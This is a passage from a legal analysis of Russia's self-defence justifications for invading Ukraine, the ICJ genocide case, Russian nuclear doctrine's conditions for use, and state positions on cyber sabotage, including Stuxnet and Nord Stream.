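Collective self-defence is the only one of the three that takes the form of an Article 51 claim, with a victim and a request for help. It fails unless Donetsk and Luhansk were states. If they were part of Ukraine, then Ukraine was fighting rebels on its own soil, and the rebels could not invite a foreign army. No UN member except Russia had recognised them when Russia invaded. The European Court of Human Rights has since found that Russia had effective control of the separatist areas from May 2014, so the republics' request came from authorities that depended on Russia.

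Russia again responds by invoking self-determination. Nebenzia told the Council on 23 February that, under the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, a state can insist on its territorial integrity only if its government represents the whole people. He said Ukraine's did not, since it had come to power in a coup and turned guns on Russian speakers. Lawyers disagree on whether the passage he quoted creates any right to secede. Even those who think it does usually limit that right to cases of extreme persecution. Ukraine had also held two presidential elections since 2014.

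Putin connected this argument to Kosovo more explicitly when he met the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, in Moscow in April. He said the ICJ's advisory opinion on Kosovo allowed the republics to declare independence, so Russia could recognise them and then defend them under Article 51. Guterres answered that the UN did not recognise Kosovo.

Even if both republics were states, Russia's claim would still require an armed attack on them. Shelling across the front line had increased in the week before the invasion, but the UN counted about 25 civilians killed in the fighting, on both sides, in all of 2021. Russia had also recognised the republics within borders that included large areas they had never held. On that view, a Ukrainian garrison that simply stayed in a city like Mariupol was occupying foreign territory.

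Proportionality is also a problem for Russia's claim. Attacking the artillery around Donetsk might have counted as defending the republics, but sending armoured columns to Kyiv, hundreds of kilometres away, and aiming to "demilitarise" the whole country went beyond that. Putin said in his speech announcing the invasion that Russia had no plan to occupy Ukrainian territory. In September 2022, Russia declared the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, including Donetsk and Luhansk, whose independence it had claimed to be defending.

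### The genocide allegation in court

Two days after the invasion, Ukraine sued Russia under the 1948 Genocide Convention, which allows any party to bring a dispute about genocide to the ICJ. Ukraine asked the Court to declare that it had committed no genocide and that Russia could not lawfully use force on the basis of a false accusation.

Russia did not attend the hearings, but argued in a paper to the Court that the operation was based on Article 51 and customary law, and that Putin's remarks about genocide described only "a general humanitarian environment". This was a sensible way to contest the Court's jurisdiction, but it meant abandoning Putin's stated purpose for the war as a legal ground.

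On 16 March the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. Thirteen judges voted for the order, and only the Russian and Chinese judges voted against it, according to the Peace Palace Library's *Allegations of Genocide Case (Ukraine v. Russian Federation)*. In the ICJ's *Allegations of Genocide* (2022), the Court said that it had seen no evidence of genocide on Ukrainian territory, and that it was "doubtful" that the Convention allows one state to use force in another to stop an alleged genocide. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Provisional Measures Order* calls it intriguing that the Court did not cite Article 2(4) here and referred more vaguely to the "spirit and aims of the United Nations".

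The omission reflected a weakness in Ukraine's case. The Court could hear only a dispute under the Genocide Convention, but the obvious objection to the invasion is that it violated the Charter. Judge Bennouna (2022), who voted for the order, wrote that the Court had "clearly failed" to identify a right under the Convention that the order would protect.

Two years later, in February 2024, the Court largely accepted this view, deciding by twelve votes to four that it had no jurisdiction over Russia's use of force or its recognition of the republics. The judges reasoned that even if Russia had accused Ukraine in bad faith, abusing a treaty to justify an invasion does not breach that treaty. They added that a state may not rely on the duty to prevent genocide to go beyond what the rest of international law permits, and that it remains responsible for its acts whether or not a court can hear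 the case. By fifteen votes to one, they allowed Ukraine to proceed with its request for a finding that there is no credible evidence it committed genocide.

The ICJ has therefore not ruled on whether the invasion was lawful, and it will not do so in this case. It lacks jurisdiction over that question, so the absence of a ruling does not vindicate Russia. The General Assembly had no such limit, and on 2 March 2022 it voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's "aggression".

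In November 2024 Russia filed counter-claims accusing Ukraine of genocide under the convention that it had earlier said was irrelevant. The Court admitted all eight in December 2025 by eleven votes to four (Ruseishvili and Solomakha, 2026, *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v. Russia Genocide Case*). The judges decided only that they would hear the accusations along with Ukraine's claim, but the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the Court had sided with Russia, TASS reported.

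Russia may regret bringing counter-claims that accuse Ukraine of genocide. Foysal (2026), in *The Ukrainian Genocide Allegations Case Revisited after the Russia's Counter-claims Admissibility Order*, points out that Russia now has to prove genocide by "fully conclusive" evidence, a standard it urged on the Court when it was itself accused. Before the counter-claims, Ukraine had to prove that there was no credible evidence for Russia's allegation. Foysal expects Russia to fail, and thinks failure would imply that the invasion was illegal on Russia's own terms. That inference fits what Putin told the Russian public better than it fits Russia's legal claim, since Russia has already told the Court that the operation did not depend on the genocide allegation. Even a finding of genocide would not justify the invasion, because the Genocide Convention gives no right to invade.

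Ukraine's next filing is due on 7 December 2026 and Russia's on 7 December 2027, according to Ukrinform's *Genocide case*, so a judgment is a long way off. Russia never obeyed the Court's order to suspend its operations. In November 2026, Ukrinform reported, Ukraine's ambassador to the UN, Andrii Melnyk, urged the General Assembly and the Security Council to respond to Russia's failure to comply with the Court's rulings.

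### NATO as a future threat

In the longest part of his speech, which was about NATO, Putin argued for preventive force. He said that a foreign military presence near Russia, once established, would stay "for decades to come or maybe forever", and he called this a matter of life and death. He recalled that in 1941 the Soviet Union had put off urgent preparations to avoid provoking Germany, and that millions of people had died as a result. He also said that a showdown with Ukraine's nationalists and their backers was "only a matter of time", and that they aspired to nuclear weapons.

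The threats Putin described did not amount to an imminent attack. Ukraine was not close to joining NATO, had no nuclear weapons, and faced a Russian force of well over 100,000 troops on its borders. The causal test of imminence does not help Russia's case, since Putin predicted an attack but gave no evidence that anyone intended one. His comparison with 1941 also works against him, because Russia was the state that had massed an army for an invasion in February 2022. A Soviet strike on the German armies in June 1941 would have been anticipatory self-defence, since Germany had by then massed some three million soldiers and Hitler had ordered the invasion.

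At the Victory Day parade on 9 May 2022, Putin went further and called the invasion a preemptive response to aggression. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin delivers speech at Victory Day parade in Moscow* (2022) reports that he cited preparations for "another punitive operation in Donbass", an invasion of Russia's historical lands, including Crimea, and Kyiv's statements about acquiring nuclear weapons. Evidence of a planned offensive against Crimea would support a claim of anticipatory self-defence, at least for those who accept that Crimea is Russian, but Russia has published none that persuaded other governments. The claim about nuclear weapons is an argument for preventive force, like the one Israel made for its 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor. Moscow called that strike a violation of the Charter.

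Putin's other reply to his critics is that Western governments did the same or worse. In February he cited the bombing of Belgrade without the Council's approval, the invasion of Iraq over weapons that did not exist, and Libya. He called Western operations in Syria, without its government's approval, "aggression and intervention". Some of these complaints are sound, but they are hard to reconcile with his own record, since in 2002 he reserved the right to bomb Georgia without its approval. Russia has also always maintained that the Belgrade campaign was illegal, so that campaign cannot make the invasion of Ukraine legal.

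### China's position

China has neither endorsed nor rejected Russia's claim of self-defence. On 25 February 2022 it abstained, with India and the United Arab Emirates, on a draft Security Council resolution that deplored Russia's aggression. Eleven members voted in favour, and Russia vetoed it. The sponsors had reportedly softened the text and removed a reference to Chapter VII to secure China's abstention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania (2022) argued that Article 27 required Russia to abstain as a party to the dispute. The argument had some force because the draft did not invoke Chapter VII, but the Council has long neglected that rule.

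China abstained again in the General Assembly on 2 March 2022, and in October when the Assembly condemned Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions. It had also abstained on Crimea in 2014. In April 2022, however, it voted against suspending Russia from the UN Human Rights Council.

Chinese diplomats say that every country's sovereignty, including Ukraine's, deserves respect and that Russia's "legitimate security concerns" about NATO should be taken seriously. In a February 2023 position paper, China put sovereignty and the UN Charter first, then argued that no country should seek security at others' expense. It did not name an aggressor or mention Article 51. Chinese officials have avoided saying that Russia's concerns justified force.

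Taiwan probably explains much of this caution. Russia recognised a breakaway territory, signed a defence treaty with it, received its request for help and sent in an army. If those steps were lawful, the United States could lawfully do the same with Taiwan. China has not recognised the Donbas republics or Russia's annexations, just as it did not recognise South Ossetia, Abkhazia or Kosovo. It can support Russia against NATO and sanctions without accepting this part of Russia's argument.

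Judges do not speak for their governments, although Xue Hanqin, the Chinese judge at the ICJ, is sometimes cited as a guide to Beijing's view. In a declaration published by the ICJ (2022), Xue explained voting against the March order by arguing that recognition and the use of force fall outside the Genocide Convention. Most of the Court accepted this point about jurisdiction in 2024, when Xue also voted to let Ukraine's remaining claim go ahead.

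### Applying Russia's reasoning to Russia

Russia's neighbours could use each of these arguments against it. In October 2022 Ukraine's parliament declared Chechnya a territory under temporary Russian occupation. By Russia's reasoning on the Donbas, Ukraine could recognise an exiled Chechen government, sign a treaty with it and send troops at its request. The Chechens would have a stronger claim than the Donbas republics to have suffered under their own government, since Russia's wars in Chechnya killed tens of thousands of civilians.

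Putin's argument about Pankisi would extend to cyberattacks by criminals in Russia. If they shut down another country's hospitals and Moscow was unable or unwilling to arrest them, that country could claim a right to strike the people and machines responsible on Russian soil. It would still have to show that the damage was grave enough to be an armed attack.

Putin's argument that future threats justify self-defence has almost no limit. In January 2022 Ukraine could see an invasion force assembling on three sides. Under his reasoning, it could lawfully have bombed that force weeks before the attack, and its case would have been much stronger than his. Finland or Poland could argue today that missiles in Russia's western regions threaten their existence and will stay for decades. Ukraine no longer needs such arguments, because it has suffered an armed attack and may hit military targets in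 Russia under the ordinary law of self-defence.

A government planning to destroy a Russian AI laboratory could borrow the same language. It could call the program a matter of life and death and say that waiting would repeat the mistake of 1941. Putin gave Russia one possible answer in February 2022, when he contrasted military bases, which stay, with technology, which changes rapidly: "One day there is one leader, and tomorrow another". The attacker would have to argue that a lead in advanced AI might also be permanent. Russia's lawyers could more easily answer, correctly, that no armed attack had occurred. Russia's own conduct in Ukraine would not deprive it of the Charter's protection, though Russia would lose a good deal of sympathy because of it.

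## Russian nuclear doctrine and attacks on critical state facilities

Russia publishes the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons and, unlike China, does not promise never to use them first. One condition is an attack on facilities that its nuclear forces need in order to respond to an enemy. Ukraine has hit early-warning radars and nuclear-capable bombers, both of which arguably qualify. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after these attacks.

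### What changed in November 2024

Putin signed the Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence on 2 June 2020. *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (Bugos, 2020) notes that Russia had never before consolidated and published this policy. However, *Russia Clarifies Its Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (Sokov, 2020) found that the document added little to the military doctrines of 2000, 2010 and 2014.

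Putin approved a revised version on 19 November 2024, just after the United States let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia. Moscow had warned that this step would change the nature of the conflict, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The table compares the conditions for nuclear use in the two versions. It uses an American translation of the first, CNA's *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), and the official English text of the second, the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024).

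| Condition | June 2020 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launch | Reliable information that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies | Unchanged |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Use against the territory of Russia or its allies | Adds use against Russian forces and facilities abroad |
| Critical facilities | Enemy action against critically important state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Unchanged |
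| Conventional aggression | Against Russia, when "the very existence of the state is in jeopardy" | Against Russia or Belarus, when it creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty and/or territorial integrity |
| Massed air attack | No such condition | Reliable information that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and crossed Russia's border |

Russia also changed its rules on who counts as an attacker. Aggression by one member of an alliance now counts as aggression by the whole alliance, and aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support counts as a joint attack by both. The Russian news site Pronedra points out that these rules are separate from the conditions for using nuclear weapons. If Ukraine attacks Russia with American help, Moscow may treat the United States as a co-attacker, but the doctrine allows a nuclear response only if one of the five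 conditions is also met.

Russia made some deletions in 2024 that attracted less attention. In 2020 it had stated that it regarded nuclear weapons "exclusively" as a means of deterrence, and the 2024 text omits that word. Russia also removed compliance with arms control obligations from its principles of deterrence.

Russia does not appear to have revised the document since then. Pronedra treated the 2024 text as current on 2 December 2026.

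### Facilities that a nuclear response depends on

A government that expects to lose its ability to retaliate may prefer to use its nuclear weapons while it still can, and the condition on critical facilities is a warning not to put Russia in that position. The official English version refers to "actions by an adversary affecting" these facilities. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), which prints the Russian original with an American translation, uses "a strike" instead. This is too narrow because the Russian noun (*vozdeistvie*) covers any kind of effect, so a cyberattack would qualify as well as a missile strike.

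The wording also describes the facility rather than the result of the attack. Read literally, it covers even an attack that fails or does little damage, as long as losing the facility *would* disrupt a nuclear response. The attacker does not have to know what the facility is for.

The required link to a nuclear response narrows the condition. Most army bases, ministries and factories could be destroyed without preventing a Russian submarine from firing. The Russian word translated as "disrupt" (*sryv*) also suggests a breakdown of the response rather than a delay. Russia maintains spare command posts and communication links so that no single loss would cause such a breakdown. The better these backups are, the fewer facilities meet the condition.

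### A critical threat to sovereignty or territory

Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, connects the new wording on conventional aggression with the autumn of 2022, when Russia's army was retreating and Moscow announced the annexation of Ukrainian regions and promised to protect them with all available means. Losing these regions would not have ended the Russian state, and even Russia's supporters mostly did not recognise them as Russian. A nuclear threat to keep them was therefore hard to reconcile with a doctrine that allowed a nuclear response to conventional aggression only when the state's existence was in danger. Podvig takes the revision as a sign that Russian leaders saw this weakness, but doubts that the new wording made their case much stronger.

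*Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024) reports that Putin previewed the change in September 2024, when he spoke of a critical threat "to our sovereignty". The final text added territorial integrity, which is a much lower threshold than survival, since a state can survive the loss of a province. When Putin signed the document, Ukraine held cities that Russia claims, such as Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, so by Moscow's account it was already violating Russia's territorial integrity.

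The threshold for nuclear use therefore depends almost entirely on the word "critical", and Pronedra notes that Russia has published no measure for it, such as a number of incidents or an amount of damage. The best indication comes from the Kursk region. Ukrainian troops with weapons from nuclear states invaded this undisputed Russian territory in August 2024 and still held part of it when the new text took effect. In May 2025 Putin said there had been no need to use nuclear weapons, because Russia's other forces were sufficient.

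Even if an attack clearly meets a condition for nuclear use, Russia only "reserves the right" to use nuclear weapons, and the president decides whether to use them. Russia's principles of deterrence include keeping adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. Johnson writes in *Russia's Deceptive Nuclear Policy* that Russia no doubt has secret nuclear guidance and would never publish it. The public document is a message to opponents, so it may differ from the plans Russian officers would follow.

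### Applying the conditions to three targets

Suppose an attacker plants software in the network that carries orders from Russia's General Staff to its missile regiments, and the software cuts off half the regiments. Few cases would meet the critical-facilities condition more clearly. The case would be weaker if a backup channel still delivered the orders. Software that only copied messages would be harder to classify, because spying does not obviously "affect" the network but can look the same as preparation for sabotage. A network that controls only conventional forces would not meet the condition, but an outsider may be unable to tell which forces a network controls, because nuclear and conventional forces can share cables and satellites.

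Losing an ordinary power station would not meet any of Russia's conditions for using nuclear weapons. Losing a nuclear power station or a large dam would come closer, because Russia lists attacks on environmentally hazardous facilities among the dangers that nuclear deterrence is meant to neutralise. But that list is separate from the conditions for use, and it also includes large military exercises near Russia's borders and the expansion of alliances. In August 2025 the operator of the Kursk nuclear power station said that a Ukrainian drone had damaged a transformer and forced a reactor to halve its output, but Russia did not treat the attack as a matter for nuclear deterrence.

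The answer would be different if the station were a command post's only source of power, but this is unlikely because such sites normally have generators. It could also be different if the attack were one of hundreds that left much of the country without electricity in winter. If a large wave of missiles from abroad hit the station, Russia could invoke the condition on massed air attacks, which depends on the means of attack, whatever the target.

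Dmitry Medvedev, now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, argued for a broader reading of the doctrine in the *Moscow Journal of International Law* in November 2026. According to the state news site Vesti, he wrote that a massed non-nuclear air attack capable of causing man-made or environmental disasters in effect raises the question of using nuclear weapons first. He concluded that the doctrine in effect allows a preventive strike if the state's existence is in danger or if Russia has suffered "unacceptable damage". This conflates the doctrine's list of dangers with its conditions for nuclear use. In the doctrine, "unacceptable damage" refers to what Russia would inflict on an adversary. Medvedev also conceded that the doctrine does not directly provide for a preventive strike, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

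An AI data centre is the weakest candidate for meeting Russia's conditions for nuclear use, none of which mentions computing or industry. If an attack destroyed a commercial data centre near Moscow while it was training a language model, Russia would lose money and time, but its nuclear forces could respond as before. The loss of one building is also unlikely to be a critical threat to sovereignty if the occupation of part of Kursk was not.

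This would change if the centre also processed early-warning data or ran software that nuclear commanders relied on, and no other facility could do that work. The attacker might not know about the work, and Russia would have a reason to exaggerate it afterwards. Russian officials might also argue that a country without its own advanced AI cannot remain sovereign. But the doctrine's condition on threats to sovereignty requires aggression with conventional weapons, so this argument would apply more readily to a missile strike than to malware.

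### The attacks on radars and bombers

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two early-warning radars, one at Armavir in southern Russia and the other near Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine. Satellite images showed damage to a radar building at Armavir, but the evidence of damage at Orsk was much weaker. An American official told *The Washington Post* that these sites had not supported the war against Ukraine, and that hitting them could make Moscow think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia used the radars to monitor Ukraine's military activities.

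The condition on critical facilities was already in force, and whether the radars met it depends on what counts as a nuclear response. Losing a radar is serious if Russia plans to launch its missiles before the enemy's land, because it then needs early warning, but matters much less if Russia plans to absorb the attack first. Russia also had other radars and warning satellites. It did not use nuclear weapons, and six months later it left the condition unchanged.

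The attack on the bombers did more damage. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks that it had smuggled into Russia, and struck air bases as far away as Siberia. Estimates of the damage differ widely:

- Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's bombers that carry cruise missiles.
- American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10.
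- Russia's defence ministry admitted that several aircraft had caught fire, and a deputy foreign minister said that Russia would repair the damaged ones.

Russia's nuclear forces include bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. The missiles and submarines carry most of the warheads, and the drones did not hit them, so Russia could still have responded to a nuclear attack even if Ukraine's figures were correct. Russia was also using these bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which made it easier to treat the raid as part of the existing war. Moscow called the raid terrorism, and Putin told Trump that Russia would have to respond. On 6 June Russia fired hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Kyiv and other cities, all with conventional warheads.

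Neither attack shows what the condition means, because the president may decline to use nuclear weapons even when an attack meets it. The attacks are better evidence of how much damage Russia's leaders would tolerate from Ukraine.

### Useful ambiguity or worn-out threats

Many analysts think Russia keeps its nuclear threshold vague on purpose, because an opponent who does not know where the limit is has to stay well away from it. Fear of escalation was one reason the United States took so long to let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* describes the 2024 revision as a deliberate attempt to frighten Ukraine's Western partners. *The One Ring and How to Destroy It*, from the Italian institute IAI, traces the idea to the Russian analyst Sergei Karaganov, who urged Putin in 2023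 to lower the threshold and revive the fear of nuclear war. PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* describes the same motive, but does not assess nuclear use in Ukraine as more likely after the change, and interprets the revision as a sign that Russia's conventional forces had weakened.

Others think that Russia's threats have lost credibility because Russia keeps repeating them without acting on them. The Latvian commentary *Krievijas kodolšantāža* (nra.lv, 2026) calls the threats predictable and observes that Western governments keep crossing Moscow's red lines. Starchak (2024) argues in *Is Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Worth the Paper It's Written On?* that the red lines are only really visible on the battlefield.

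Podvig adds that the doctrine itself weakened the threats. After the international outcry of 2022, Russian officials cited its narrow conditions as evidence that they had no plans to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and Moscow declared that it "does not admit of expansive interpretation". Russia broadened the doctrine's wording two years later, and its statements since then have been mixed. On 1 October 2026 Putin said that weapons of mass destruction must never be used, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026). In his November article, Medvedev claimed that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. But he added that Russia weighs any response against the damage it has suffered, according to Sanders's *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (2026).

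The war in Ukraine mostly supports the sceptics, but it is a poor guide to how Russia would respond to an attack by the United States. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so when its drones hit a radar, Russian commanders had little reason to fear that nuclear missiles would follow within minutes. If American weapons hit the same radar, the commanders would have to consider that possibility. The Ukrainian precedent is more useful for an attack on a data centre with no military role. It suggests that Russia would not use nuclear weapons, but Russia could still retaliate with conventional missiles or sabotage.

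### Why a threshold is not a legal justification

Russia's doctrine sets out when it might use nuclear weapons, but any use would still have to meet the Charter's conditions for self-defence and comply with the law of armed conflict. For example, a cyberattack that briefly disables part of a nuclear command network might satisfy the doctrine without being grave enough to count as an armed attack under the Charter.

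According to Lenta.ru, Medvedev also wrote that if Western governments gave Kyiv nuclear weapons, openly or secretly, Russia might have to take a "preemptive" decision to neutralise the danger. This would be preventive force, which Moscow rejected when Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

Vesti reports that Medvedev cited the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion for legal support. In that opinion, the Court said it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. This was not permission, though Pronedra notes that some people read it that way. The Court also found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict.

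The opinion supports the current doctrine less well than it supported the old one. The 2020 condition on conventional aggression required danger to "the very existence of the state", which was close to the Court's phrase. A critical threat to territorial integrity can fall well short of that, so Russia's lower threshold goes beyond the one case the Court left open.

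## Covert sabotage: cyber operations and the Nord Stream pipelines

A government that secretly sabotages a foreign facility usually denies it, so it never has to give the Security Council the legal justification that usually follows an open bombing. The best evidence of how states classify covert attacks therefore comes from victims' complaints and from governments' published papers on cyber operations.

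China and Russia both published papers on international law and cyber operations in 2021. China treats almost any unauthorised entry into a foreign network as a breach of sovereignty. Russia does not define a breach and wants a new treaty. Neither specifies when a cyber operation would amount to an armed attack.

### China's rule against unauthorised entry

China's first paper, from October 2021, covers rule-making in cyberspace. CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, reproduces its main passages in *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*. China accepts that the UN Charter's rules on sovereignty, force and non-intervention apply online. But it wants states to handle the law on resorting to force "with prudence", so that cyberspace does not become a battlefield. It also asks for new legal instruments.

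The second paper, the Chinese government's *China’s Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, followed in December and is stricter. It forbids states to access another state's information infrastructure without permission, and bars espionage as well as damage. It calls an infringement of sovereignty "a wrongful act under international law" and includes "unauthorized penetration" of networks among its examples. That sentence is awkwardly worded and could be read as covering only intrusions that disrupt or damage something, but the separate ban on access makes it more likely that it covers all unauthorized intrusions.

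On that reading, a foreign agency that copies a single file from a bank in Shanghai has broken international law. Few governments would go that far. Norway also treats sovereignty as a binding rule, but says in a United Nations compendium of national positions that collecting information is not in itself illegal.

China accepts that one operation can violate sovereignty, the rule of non-intervention and the ban on force. It gives no threshold for what counts as force and does not mention Article 51 of the UN Charter. Its closest reference to self-defence is a right to take "lawful and reasonable measures" under the Charter, a phrase vague enough to include it.

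A newer paper, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), concentrates on sabotage. It says that no country may sabotage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means, including energy, finance and the defence technology industry. It does not list AI laboratories or data centres, though a laboratory or data centre that worked for the military might count as part of the defence industry. The paper also affirms each country's right to choose its own path in AI.

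### Why Russia wants a treaty

In its contribution to the same compendium, which came out of a UN group of governmental experts, Russia agrees that the Charter's principles apply, but says that applying them to information technology "should not be automatic", because people can act anonymously online. It lists sovereign equality, non-interference and the non-use of force among those principles, but not self-defence.

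Russia wants a binding rule that accusations against states must be substantiated, and says nobody should publicly blame a state without technical evidence. CCDCOE's *National position of the Russian Federation (2021)* also quotes Russia's view that countermeasures may not involve force.

Hackers' anonymity is a weak argument for a new treaty, because a treaty would not make them easier to identify. Norway argues that linking a hacker to a government is a question of evidence and does not make the law itself unclear. Anonymity is still a problem, since a state that misidentifies its attacker may retaliate against the wrong country.

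Russia probably has other reasons for wanting a UN treaty. Without one, the law develops through the positions that governments publish. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, find that these positions tend to draw on the Tallinn Manual, a study by experts whom the NATO-affiliated centre convened. In June 2021 the Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations complained of "some actors" imposing their own "rules of the game". Russia would have a say in the text of a UN treaty. It could also press for limits on foreign information that it considers destabilising, though Western governments regard such limits as censorship.

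Lumiste (2023) notes in *There and Back Again* that Russia has proposed draft treaties or outlines several times. Until states agree on one, Russia can keep arguing that the law is unsettled, including the law that applies to its own operations.

### Britain's narrower rule

The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) takes nearly the opposite position. Britain calls sovereignty a fundamental concept but does not think it creates a separate rule for cyber operations. It treats the rule of non-intervention, which prohibits only coercive interference, as the main limit on operations below the level of force. Britain is much more willing than China or Russia to discuss self-defence. It says a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its scale and effects match those of a conventional one, and that the victim may respond with conventional weapons.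 It also sees no general duty to publish the evidence behind an accusation.

Suppose a foreign agency breaks into a power company's network and copies its plans. A year later it cuts off a city's electricity for an evening to force the government to drop a tariff. Finally it wrecks the turbines, killing several people. Under the strict Chinese rule, the agency acted unlawfully from the moment it entered the network. Under the British view, copying the plans broke no rule, the blackout was probably a prohibited intervention, and wrecking the turbines could be an armed attack.

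Each position suits the government that holds it. Britain has a large signals intelligence agency and would not want to outlaw its daily work. Treating sovereignty as a rule in its own right lets China protest at any intrusion it finds without having to prove damage. Most governments that have taken a position agree with China, though few of them extend the rule to ordinary spying.

### Why neither wants to discuss armed attack

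China and Russia have already accepted more than their papers suggest. Schmitt and Pakkam point out that UN expert groups that included all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that the Charter applies to cyber operations. The 2021 report says it applies "in its entirety", which must include Article 51. Every state that has addressed the threshold for a use of force judges it by the operation's effects.

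However, a round of these talks collapsed in 2017 over a text that mentioned self-defence. Cuba objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations, and according to Western accounts, China and Russia also opposed the text.

Escalation is a reasonable worry, but Beijing and Moscow also have a self-interested reason not to say that a cyber operation can be an armed attack. If it can, the United States could respond to one with missiles, based on intelligence it refuses to publish, and they would rather not provide the legal argument. Neither has ruled that argument out, however, and they may want to use it themselves if someone wrecks one of their facilities with malicious software. Russia's nuclear doctrine already covers any action "affecting" certain critical facilities, so it allows for a nuclear response to acts that Russia's legal paper does not classify.

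### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Outside experts estimated that it had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, and Iran's president admitted that enemies had caused problems for "a limited number" of them.

The United States and Israel have never officially admitted responsibility for Stuxnet, but the evidence against them is strong. In 2012 *The New York Times*, relying on American, European and Israeli participants, reported that the two countries had built it together and that Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama had approved its use.

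The Tallinn Manual classifies Stuxnet as a use of force because it destroyed equipment, but its experts disagreed on whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack. Iran did not claim self-defence at the Security Council. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Arabia's state oil company, which many analysts interpreted as retaliation for Stuxnet.

Russia complained about safety. In January 2011 its ambassador to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, said the software could have caused "a new Chernobyl" at Bushehr, the Iranian power station Russia was building, and asked NATO to investigate. He evidently wanted an inquiry more than a legal ruling.

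In 1981 the UN Security Council condemned Israel's air raid on Iraq's reactor within two weeks. It never debated Stuxnet, which also damaged a nuclear program by force. No state admitted to the Stuxnet attack, so other governments had no self-defence claim to reject. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they thought such sabotage lawful, and a state that sabotaged a foreign AI program could not rely on that silence.

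### The National Time Service Center

On 19 October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. The ministry alleged that the NSA stole information from employees' phones from March 2022, entered the center's computers from April 2023, and tried to penetrate a precision timing system between August 2023 and June 2024 (Cui 2025, *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*).

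The ministry said it had evidence but did not include it in its social media post, according to Fortune (2025). In a published technical analysis, China's national computer emergency centre likened some of the software to known NSA tools. The similarity is relevant but not conclusive, because hackers leaked many of those tools in 2017 and others could have copied them. The NSA generally neither confirms nor denies such allegations. The accusation is plausible, since a timing centre that serves the armed forces is an obvious intelligence target.

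The ministry listed the harm that disrupting Beijing Time could have caused, including power cuts, financial failures and failed space launches, without claiming that anyone had disrupted it. In correspondingly mild legal language, it accused the United States of infringing other countries' "cyber sovereignty" and violating international norms, but did not allege a use of force or an armed attack.

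By the standard of the December 2021 paper, the NSA had committed a wrongful act, and China could have demanded reparation or announced countermeasures. The only response Cui describes is the ministry's help in improving the center's defences. The accusation came eleven days before Xi met Trump in South Korea, and Beijing may have wanted to embarrass Washington without ending the talks.

### The Nord Stream explosions

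On 26 September 2022, explosions in the Baltic Sea wrecked three of the four lines of Nord Stream 1 and 2, gas pipelines from Russia to Germany. Russia had stopped deliveries through Nord Stream 1 weeks earlier, and Nord Stream 2 had never entered service.

Russia described the Nord Stream blasts as terrorism. Its prosecutors opened a case over "international terrorism", TASS reports, while its diplomats wrote of an "act of sabotage". Moscow blamed the United States and Britain but did not claim to have suffered an armed attack. That claim would have been difficult to make because the blasts happened outside Russian territory and damaged pipelines owned by companies registered in Switzerland. It would also have put Russia under pressure to use force against a nuclear power. Terrorism is a crime that states can investigate and prosecute, and Russia later made formal complaints to Germany and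 other European countries under UN anti-terrorism treaties.

At the Security Council, Russia proposed an international commission, appointed by the secretary-general, to investigate the sabotage of the pipelines. China co-sponsored the draft resolution, and its spokesman said a UN inquiry could work alongside national ones and "lead to the truth sooner", according to Security Council Report (2023). On 27 March 2023 only Brazil, China and Russia voted for the draft. The other twelve members abstained, so it failed without a veto, six votes short of the nine it needed.

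The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Draft Resolution Establishing Commission to Investigate Sabotage* summarizes the debate. Most of those who abstained wanted Denmark, Germany and Sweden to finish their own investigations first. Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, warned that these could take years and that someone might hide evidence. France asked why Russia wanted an inquiry when it had already named the culprit. Gabon also abstained, but its ambassador said that national investigations in African countries do not receive such deference.

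Nebenzia supported his accusation against Washington with an article by the American journalist Seymour Hersh and a remark by President Joe Biden. Russia had told the UN that a state should produce technical evidence before blaming another for a cyber incident, and neither source comes close to that standard.

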